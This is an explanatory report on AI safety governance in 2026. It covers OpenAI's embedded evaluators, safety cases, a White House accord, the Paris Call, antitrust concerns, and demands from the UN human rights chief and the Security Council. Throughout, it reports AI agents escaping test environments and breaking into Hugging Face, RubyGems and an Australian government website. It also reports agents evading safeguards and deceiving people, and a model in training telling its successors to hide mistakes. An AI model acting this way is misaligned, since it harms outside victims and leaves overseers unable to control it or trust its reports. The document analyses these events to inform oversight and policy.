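These terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts it and is not on OpenAI's approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

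Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms give Apollo some protection against censorship, but a worried employee has no private way to contact Apollo.

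Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's main criticisms match those of several safety researchers. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

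Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the assessments but observed that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems the most important omission. The assessors may find dangerous behaviour in a model, but no outsider checks, for example, whether staff respond to alerts as quickly as OpenAI has said they should.

A dispute over dismissals at OpenAI makes open conversations less likely. The company fired three safety researchers earlier in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said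 former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI also proposed in September that developers make a safety case before further frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases.

Under a framework based on capability thresholds, a developer can often continue until tests suggest that a model has become dangerous. The proposal would instead require a safety case to justify continuing, and inconclusive tests would count against the developer. Inconclusive results are common, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge.

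A safety case is also better suited to the training accidents of 2026 than a pre-release test, because the developer would have to explain before starting a run why its agents could not escape, or why it would catch them in time. OpenAI has described the November assessments as complementing its safety cases, and Transluce will see some of the documents. But OpenAI apparently still decides whether the explanation is good enough, so outside assessors can criticise a weak argument but cannot stop the training run.

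### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump presented. The accord covers internal safety controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Its commitment to outside checks is firmer than that in the 2023 White House commitments.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Each company chooses its own auditor and can presumably limit what the auditor examines. A board committee has more authority inside a company than an evaluator does, but its members are directors of the company they oversee. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, so this part of the accord probably required little change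 there.

OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Thezvi noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, because an auditor does not need to work like an employee. The accord could therefore hold companies to an easier standard than their leaders had set a few weeks before.

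The accord was probably not the only reason for OpenAI's action. Altman had made his pledge 17 days before the signing, and California sued OpenAI in November, the same month as the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Anthropic had also promised embedded evaluators before it signed. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named embedded evaluators since.

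### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November. The French presidency listed the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, along with the US Treasury Secretary and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

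The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Security. Macron has said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders signed it. That is more than the presidency listed for the meeting, perhaps because the text remained open to new signatories.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives a detailed account of the text. Developers promised to:

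- tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks;
- help qualified independent experts evaluate those systems;
- establish ways to interrupt a system's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to create a common framework for evaluating risks, building on an existing international network of government AI testers. They will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They promised to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public collection, which would make it easier to compare companies. They agreed to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

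Two of the governments' promises fill gaps in earlier texts. The governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, so an employee who feared talking to an evaluator could go to a public authority instead. They also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, though this would not guarantee compensation.

In other respects the Paris text looks weaker than the Seoul commitments. The ability to interrupt a system is useful, but the published accounts mention no promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high. The presidency's announcement also set out no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would raise the subject at the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states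 could supervise models in different ways, so a single set of rules may be hard to agree on.

### Could coordination break competition law?

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has objected that coordination between developers may breach that law or entrench the leading companies. The FTC has separately opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers.

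Competition law generally requires companies to decide independently what to make and when to sell it. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, their customers would wait longer and the two companies would spend less on competing with each other. The agreement could be illegal even if the companies were sincerely concerned about safety.

The risk of a competition case depends a lot on how developers coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes four schemes. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, several developers use the same auditor and all agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. The collective agreement looks the most exposed,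 because rivals decide together to hold back products. The legal requirement looks the safest, because the companies would be obeying the law.

Much of what developers promised in autumn 2026 avoids problems with competition law, because a company can admit evaluators, write a safety case or appoint a board committee without agreeing anything with a rival. The law becomes a serious obstacle when companies try to set limits on development together, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would slow development down. Informal encouragement from the White House might not protect companies that do this, but legislation could.

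In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for such legislation. He presented its five central elements as a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Even limits set by law could entrench the leading developers. Anthropic can afford expensive evaluations more easily than a small competitor can, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. But limits that applied only to the most capable models would restrain the leaders and give others time to catch up, which makes them much less suspect than rules the leaders wrote for everybody.

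### Do the companies benefit from calling for restraint?

Some critics saw self-interest in the timing, since the US had congressional elections in November and developers were preparing stock listings. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a listing before Amodei's September essay. Companies that look responsible might attract investors and persuade the next Congress to regulate them lightly, and warnings about extremely powerful AI also advertise their products.

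Amodei's defenders can point out that he called for regulation in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, long before the filing. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but argues that its attempt to lead by example also encourages rivals to build more powerful systems.

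The companies' motives matter less if outsiders can check what they do. A company that wanted good publicity would gain most from announcing evaluators and then restricting what they could see, so OpenAI's retreat from employee-level access is worrying. A stock listing could help a little, because securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, but it would also give a company's lawyers a reason to make its safety promises vaguer.

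## What has the UN human rights office asked of developers?

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers slow down by agreement. Two days later Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sent an open letter to developers and governments. He welcomed Amodei's proposal but wanted more. He wrote that companies should immediately limit the use of AI to build better AI, and that the states that host them should make outside checks compulsory.

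Until that month, his requests had been much more general.

### From guardrails to due diligence

In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Türk said he was deeply disturbed by the potential harm from recent advances in AI. He called on businesses and governments to develop effective guardrails quickly, according to Dawn's *AI poses ‘serious risk’ for human rights, says UN*. "Guardrails" is a broad term that could cover both a chatbot filter and a criminal law. His predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, had been more specific in 2021, when she called for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights.

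By July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, Türk's position was more detailed. He wanted governments to apply existing laws, such as those on data protection and competition, and not to accept the industry's claim that self-regulation was enough. He wanted companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles. The digital rights alliance AUDRi endorsed his position in *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Call* (2023).

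In November 2025 he warned that generative AI could become a modern-day Frankenstein's monster and that human rights can be "the first casualty" when powerful companies introduce new technology, as Kurdistan24 reported in *UN Rights Chief Warns Generative AI Could Become “A Modern-Day Frankenstein's Monster”*. That month he also announced a helpdesk to advise companies, governments and civil society on business and human rights, according to UN News (2025). At the India summit in February 2026 he warned of deeper inequality and amplified bias, Sharma (2026) reported in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*. In these warnings he mostly addressed what people and institutions do with AI and said little about systems that escape their developers' control.

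His office's report of 18 June 2026, on human rights and new digital technologies, dealt mainly with states. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre summarises their duties in the usual terms of human rights law, as duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. A state respects rights when its own agencies do not violate them, as they would by using a biased system to decide who gets welfare payments. It fulfils them by taking positive steps, such as giving people a way to challenge an automated decision.

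The duty to protect matters most for frontier developers because it requires the American and Chinese governments to protect people from harm these companies cause. The office published the report about three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the report could not draw on that incident.

### The speech of 7 September

Türk sounded much more alarmed at the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September. He said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity", and called for "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety and security, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

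Turk did not explain what kind of risk he meant. A spokeswoman for his office said that failures involving powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’ to humanity*. She cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. Her claim about disruption is more modest than the one in the speech, because a long nationwide power cut would be catastrophic but would not end humanity. It is also easier to defend, because the Hugging Face breach is a small example of the kind of failure she described.

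Türk wanted the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, which The Next Web described as things the technology should never be permitted to do. Including the supply chains was shrewd because it would presumably bring in countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines and which therefore have some leverage over developers. He also asked for independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry.

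According to The Peninsula (2026), he complained that everybody acknowledged the need for governance, "but where is the action?", and said that delay benefited only the big technology companies, their owners and enablers. He then said he would write to AI companies in the coming days to urge them to take the steps "within their control to reduce risks now", according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*.

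### What Türk asked companies to do

The subject was already widely reported when he wrote. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned on 8 September, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Türk's letter was titled "To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently". He sent it to states and developers and shared it with the media, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Unlike letters from the Human Rights Council's independent experts, an open letter does not start a 60-day reply period.

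The letter began with harms that were already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation, then turned to agents. According to the letter, recent events had shown that advanced systems could bypass safeguards, deceive people and pursue goals in ways their developers had not anticipated. If such systems failed on a large scale, whole communities could lose clean water, heating and financial services, as Insider.gr's *Έκκληση για επείγουσα δράση απέναντι σε «πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους» που εγείρει η AI* reported. The letter also warned that AI was speeding up armed conflict and weakening the safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

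According to the Tribune, which gave the most detailed account of his demands, Türk wanted companies to work together on strengthening their existing controls, including automated monitoring of how models behave. This demand closely matches the problem in the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI had monitoring software but had not applied it to those tests. But monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it, and six days after the letter, OpenAI was slow to stop a training run despite an early alert.

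He also asked companies to tell each other which safeguards work and what they have learned from safety incidents. The White House commitments already covered sharing information about risks, but lessons from a company's own accidents are more useful. They are also more embarrassing, which gives companies more reason to keep them private. Competition law should be less of an obstacle to this sharing than to an agreement to delay products, because companies can explain how they contain their agents without agreeing to sell less.

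The UN human rights office said the human rights due diligence it demanded should include agreed safety standards, which companies should apply across the sector and keep improving. It also called for independent monitoring inside each company. The monitor could be an internal unit that does not report to the people building the model, or something like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI were promising at about the same time. Agreeing on standards is harder than setting up monitoring, because the companies' own thresholds differ widely.

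The office's last and most far-reaching demand was that companies immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems that then do the same, until research to make the practice safe is complete. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text contains a similar demand. A serious limit on AI-assisted research would slow a company's model development, whereas paying for monitoring and due diligence might slow it only slightly.

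### What he asked host governments to do

According to UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), Türk wrote that the few states hosting leading developers have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and hold them accountable. He also wrote that China and the United States should align their approaches so that companies and governments do not compete by lowering standards.

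Host states should arrange independent and technically competent verification of what agents can do, with access to models, documentation and testing environments. Access to the environments is valuable because a tester who sees only the model can learn that it is good at hacking, but not whether it could get out of the environment.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an American proposal that relies on CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, for verification. It says the requirement would have real force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, a government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The work therefore looks manageable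 for a government willing to fund it.

Companies should also have to report serious incidents involving agents during testing as well as after deployment, so the duty would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Companies still could not report incidents they had not noticed.

Türk thinks an independent body should then have the power to investigate immediately, with full access. METR had no such power at OpenAI. Air accident investigators in many countries come closer to what he has in mind.

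Finally, he wrote that AI systems should not have legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued in its own name. If an AI agent had this status, a developer could argue that the agent owed the damages, even though it might have no money. Türk wants responsibility to stay with identifiable humans. El Balad's *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he also asked states for clear rules on legal liability when harm occurs. It is not obvious which humans he means. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, responsibility could fall on the engineers who built the test, the managers who missed the warnings or the executives above them. Making the company liable would be simpler, but would not by itself hold any identifiable human responsible.

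For the longer term, Türk pointed states and companies to international forums, above all the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue next meets in May 2027, eight months after his letter calling for urgent action.

Some American campaigners made similar demands of lawmakers. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the US Senate in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). It called for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency would go only as far as the companies allowed. It also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, which is slightly at odds with Türk's wish for aligned rules.

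### "Self-regulation" or "co-regulation"?

According to The Tribune, Türk called industry "co-regulation" an urgently needed first step but "nowhere near sufficient". UN News, El Balad and Insider.gr instead report the term as "self-regulation", though El Balad and Insider.gr were translating.

Lawyers use "self-regulation" when an industry writes and polices its own rules, and "co-regulation" usually when it shares that work with a public authority, as with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If Türk did write "co-regulation", he may have meant companies regulating one another, which would describe Amodei's plan for common standards fairly well. The Tribune's word may well be the original, because an editor is more likely to replace an unusual term with a familiar one than the reverse.

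The difference does not matter, because he was not recommending any of them as the solution. In every account, he treated industry self-regulation as a start and wanted governments to follow it with legal duties.

### Why ask for precaution before proof?

Türk argues for limiting recursive self-improvement, although nobody has shown that it will lead to disaster. The Guiding Principles help explain his case because they put the most severe harms first.

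The Principles define severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. Many companies instead rank risks by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, which can place a very unlikely disaster below a common nuisance. Probability still counts under the Principles, but a low probability does not excuse a company from dealing with a harm that would kill people.

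Applied to frontier AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A loss of control over highly capable agents could kill many people or disable services they need to live.
2. Nobody could fully reverse that harm.
3. Nobody can yet estimate its probability well, and by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.
4. Developers should therefore reduce the risk first and continue once they can show that doing so is safe.

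The fourth step moves the burden of proof to the developer, much as OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would. It is also the step where Türk goes beyond the Guiding Principles, which require companies to prevent and mitigate harm but contain no general rule that an activity must stop until someone proves it safe. That idea comes more from environmental law, where governments sometimes restrict a chemical before scientists are certain about its effects.

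The third step needs some evidence too. Otherwise any disaster anyone could imagine would outrank every ordinary harm. There is good evidence of agents escaping their tests, but less for recursive self-improvement, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, not to build their successors. Still, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol told later versions to hide mistakes. If a model that did this were doing much of a company's research, it could pass faults on to the next model before anybody noticed. This seems enough to justify some precaution, though it does not settle how much.

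### Due diligence for an autonomous agent

Suppose a developer plans to sell an agent that maintains hospital computer systems. The agent installs updates, restarts servers and manages staff accounts, mostly without supervision.

The developer would first identify the people who could be harmed, including patients, nurses, the hospital's technicians, and outsiders whose systems the agent could reach over the internet. It would talk to some of them, or to patient groups and unions. A night nurse, for example, may know that one old server runs the monitors on a ward, which no benchmark would reveal. The developer would then rank the possible harms.

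| Possible harm | Rights affected | Can anyone put it right? | What the developer could do before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent restarts a server that runs patient monitors | Life, health | No, if a patient dies | Block its access to those servers |
| The agent sends patient records outside the hospital | Privacy | No, once others have copies | Limit its connections to an approved list |
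| The agent breaks into another organisation to finish a task | Depends on the victim | Sometimes | Give it impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the network and see what it does |
| The agent handles requests badly in some languages | Freedom from discrimination | Usually | Test it in the languages staff use |
| The hospital dismisses technicians | Work | Partly | Raise the subject with the hospital and the staff early |

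The lessons about impossible tasks and the sealed network both come from the Hugging Face breach. Due diligence covers the test because a test can harm people who have never heard of the product.

The developer would deal with the first two rows before the others, even if it thought them unlikely. It would name a manager with the authority and budget to delay the launch. If it could not keep the agent away from the patient monitors, it should not sell the agent to hospitals that run monitors this way, whatever the sales team had promised.

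In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) asks for binding requirements for risk disclosure before deployment, independent audits and structured red-teaming at companies that build high-risk systems. An auditor might ask to see the results of the impossible tasks, or try to make the agent misbehave.

After release, the developer would monitor the agent's behavior, keep a way to switch it off, report serious incidents, and give hospitals and patients a way to seek compensation. It would also have some responsibility for what its customers do. If a hospital gave the agent access to everything because that was easier, the developer could refuse to support that configuration.

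A safety framework might require none of this. An agent that competently restarts servers could be far below OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack and still cause a patient's death.

### Could anyone measure compliance?

Türk set no numerical targets or deadlines for companies, as far as the published accounts show. A company could claim to have followed half the letter after buying slightly better monitoring software and holding one meeting with competitors. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easier to check because it had a deadline.

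The demands on companies could be made more precise. A company could publish the share of its agents' activity that it monitors and how long its staff take to respond to an alert. OpenAI already has a target for this response time. Companies could also agree to share a report within a fixed number of days after an incident. The demands on states are more concrete, since it is fairly easy to see whether a country has a law on incident reports or a body that investigates incidents.

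In Türk's defence, a human rights office does not have the engineers to write a monitoring standard, and a badly chosen number could be worse than none. But he could have asked companies to publish their own targets by a certain date. Without a deadline, it is hard to tell a company that is ignoring the letter from one that is still considering it.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

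A more basic problem with the limit on recursive self-improvement is that nobody can tell exactly what it covers. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company that uses one model to grade the next model's answers. At the other extreme, a model could design, train and test its successor with no human involved. A limit that covered bug fixes would stop most work at a modern AI company, while one that covered only fully automated development might stop nothing today.

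Türk asked companies to limit the practice, which is weaker than asking them to stop, and he did not say by how much. It is also unclear who would decide that the safety research was complete. A developer might call it complete after a few months, while a cautious scientist might never be satisfied.

Companies could still act on a narrower version. For instance, a developer could require a person to review any change a model proposes to a later model's training code, data or monitoring before the change takes effect. This would target the risk of faults passing unnoticed from one model to the next, without restricting ordinary coding help. Review would become harder as models write more code than people can read, but it would also matter most then.

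OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement offer some starting definitions, but they mark when safeguards must get stricter and do not limit self-improvement from the outset.

Competition is also a problem, and Anthropic gave it as its reason for dropping its general promise to pause. To deal with this, Türk addressed the whole industry and asked China and the United States to align their rules. This is sensible, but he asked companies to act immediately, and the two governments may take years to agree.

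### Does existential risk crowd out present harms?

Some of the sharpest criticism of this kind of language comes from human rights campaigners. In *UN Global Digital Compact*, the digital rights group Access Now saw a threat to governance based on human rights in the growing influence of people and organisations aligned with effective altruism, many of them focused on long-term and existential risks. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, campaigners who had worked on bans on facial recognition and other surveillance tools wanted to reclaim the safety debate for social justice. Part of the worry is that a minister who spends the year on runaway AI agents may have no time for a welfare system that wrongly cuts off poor families.

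Türk clearly knew of this objection. He wrote that AI harms "are not hypothetical", and that safety must mean protecting people and communities as well as making a reliable product. He also used "existential" loosely. His phrase "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" can include losing a job or a water supply.

His demands focus more on agents and future systems than his description of the problem does. He asks for verification of agents' capabilities, company reports of incidents involving agents, and a limit on recursive self-improvement, which concerns future systems. Only his demand for due diligence would reliably catch a biased algorithm of ordinary ability, and it is one of the vaguest in the letter. A critic could fairly object that the letter proposes a body to investigate agents but gives discrimination only a paragraph.

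The two concerns need not compete, as Amnesty International showed in its response to a May 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, signed by more than 350 AI professionals. In *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023), Amnesty pointed out that some of the signatories ran the companies building the technology, and that those companies had the power to make it safe. It recommended human rights due diligence, which they could begin at once. A company that had to find out who its systems might hurt, and fix the worst problems first, would have to examine both biased decisions and escaping agents, though how thoroughly it did so would depend a good deal on who was checking.

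### The speech of 19 November

Türk spoke about AI again at the RightsX summit in Geneva, focusing more on power than on extinction. According to 24ur's *Imamo tehnologijo prihodnosti, ki jo upravljamo skoraj na srednjeveški način*, he described AI as a technology of the future that a chosen few govern in an almost medieval way, with hardly any oversight. He said five technology companies own more than 70% of the world's computing capacity for AI. Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) summarised his theme as an age-old story of power beneath something that sounds futuristic.

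This emphasis on concentrated power partly answers the campaigners, because concentrated power is a problem whether AI leads to catastrophe or only to unfair decisions on a large scale. Türk did warn that AI might soon be able to paralyse the critical infrastructure of whole communities or countries, either by itself or in the wrong hands, but he used the warning to ask who gets to decide which risks society accepts.

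He said he had written to the leading developers, urging them to adopt effective safeguards before it was too late. He said goodwill from companies would not be enough, and compared AI with milk, which has to pass many checks before a bottle reaches a shop. The comparison supports the case for rules, but it makes the checking sound easier than it is. Dairy inspectors know which bacteria to look for and have reliable tests for them, while AI developers still disagree about what a dangerous result looks like.

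Türk also made a new suggestion, that developers use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the basic guide when they train their models. One advantage of the Declaration is that no company wrote it. It would not settle every case, since a model may have to weigh one person's privacy against another's freedom of expression. A model could also know the rules and still break them, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already done.

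## What have the Security Council and the Secretary-General asked for?

The Security Council has met on AI every year since 2023 but has never adopted a request to developers. The requests came instead from scientists, company executives, ministers and the Secretary-General, speaking for themselves or their governments. At the main meeting, nine days after Türk's open letter, they directed most of their requests at governments, and the United States opposed global oversight.

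### The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025

In July 2023 Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the Council's first debate on AI, which Britain had convened, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Guterres spoke, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark warned governments not to leave AI development solely to private companies, according to the United Nations. In December 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired a meeting at which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford spoke. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025. Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi briefed it, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate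 on artificial intelligence*. The Council adopted nothing at any of these meetings.

The disagreements of 2026 were already visible in 2024. At that year's meeting Guterres asked states for "international guard-rails", while Russia warned against rules led by the West, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses. They were four of the Council's fifteen members and did not speak for the Council.

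### Why the Council met in September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting for the 23rd, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

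The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI safety belonged there. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including expertise that people can use for harm. An unnamed European diplomat gave a more dramatic reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, asking whether algorithms that interact with each other could one day trigger a war. France's argument is stronger, partly because the Council has dealt with the spread of dangerous weapons for decades. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and nobody has shown how that kind of accident could lead to a war between states.

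But the accidents were becoming an issue between governments. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that OpenAI had also confirmed its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service.

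### What the speakers asked of governments

Four people briefed the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio. Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, but he gave his own views and published the speech on his website. The table lists their proposals, drawn mainly from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Bengio's published text.

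| Subject | Altman | Amodei | Delangue | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Shared standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Global standards for testing for misuse and loss of control | Global standards for monitoring AI | Developers prove safety to independent experts |
| Incidents | Fast, accurate reports with agreed categories | Notice of incidents significant to global security | Standards for disclosure, and compulsory sharing of full agent traces | Reports of all security incidents, under a common definition |
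| Biological weapons | No specific proposal reported | A ban on using AI to develop them | No specific proposal reported | No separate ban, but lists catastrophic misuse as a threat |
| Permission to build | Companies first need strong evidence of safety | States can verify companies' and each other's commitments | No specific proposal reported | A licence, with compulsory liability insurance |

Common tests would make it easier for governments to compare different companies' models. Developers can comfortably ask for them because they already test their models and could help write the standard. But testing alone doesn't require anyone to act when a model fails, and the 2023 White House commitments had the same weakness. Amodei goes further than Altman here, proposing evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess capabilities themselves and check whether others are keeping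 their commitments.

All four speakers wanted **incident reports**, but they disagreed about which incidents to report and who should see the reports. Amodei wanted other countries to be notified of incidents that matter to global security. The Hugging Face breach exposed limited private data, so it might not have qualified. Bengio wanted developers to report every security incident, which would certainly include the breach. This would also produce a record of small failures that others could learn from.

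Altman proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Delangue wanted much more openness and suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces are the best evidence of why an agent misbehaved, and METR relied on them heavily in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face's own timeline of the attack lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc, so a short company summary could easily leave out something important. But a full trace may contain working attack methods and stolen passwords. Somebody would have to remove those before publication, and if the company did it, outsiders would again be relying on its judgement.

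Amodei offered a ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. He is probably right that states would sign it, but only because they have already agreed to most of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 obliges states to outlaw them for non-state actors. A new ban would add something if it also made states require AI developers to test whether their models can help people make these weapons, and to block that help. Without that requirement, it would mostly repeat existing law, although an easy first agreement between rivals can still be worth having.

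*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* said that governments should license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy. The training requirement matters because a licence needed only for public release would not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

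He also wants compulsory liability insurance. Insurers charge risky customers more, so a careless developer would pay more before anything went wrong. This works well for accidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, but it would probably work worse for a rare catastrophe, where insurers have little data and the damage could exceed what any of them could pay.

Bengio did not specify who would issue the licences. In aviation, national regulators license airlines while an international agency sets common standards, and a similar division could suit AI. In June, Amodei had called for a government agency that could block dangerous models, which is fairly close to licensing, but the proposal does not appear in the published accounts of his speech to the Council.

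### What they asked of companies

Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. This demanding standard, like OpenAI's proposal for safety cases, applies before a system exists. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development on its own because of safety concerns, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Going by the dates OpenAI later gave, he spoke during its 11-day pause in September, a few days after one of its models in training had reached the internet. OpenAI had evidently not met his standard for that model.

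Amodei said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. This is hard to reconcile with the company's written policy, in which Anthropic has promised since February 2026 to delay only in certain situations. Amodei may have meant the ordinary work of fixing a model before release. If he meant more, Anthropic could easily add it to the policy.

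Delangue asked developers not to keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors. His main worry was what he called the "asymmetry of powerful AI", with attackers ahead of defenders and a few companies and countries ahead of everybody else. He wanted wider use of open-source AI to spread these capabilities. This advice suits Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, but he had a good example of how safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder their victims. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

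His position conflicts with Bengio's more than the friendly tone of the meeting suggests. Once a company publishes an open model, anyone can copy it, and a regulator that later withdraws the licence cannot get the copies back. A licensing system could still allow open models after strict tests, but it would have to judge each model correctly before release.

### Is the race a choice?

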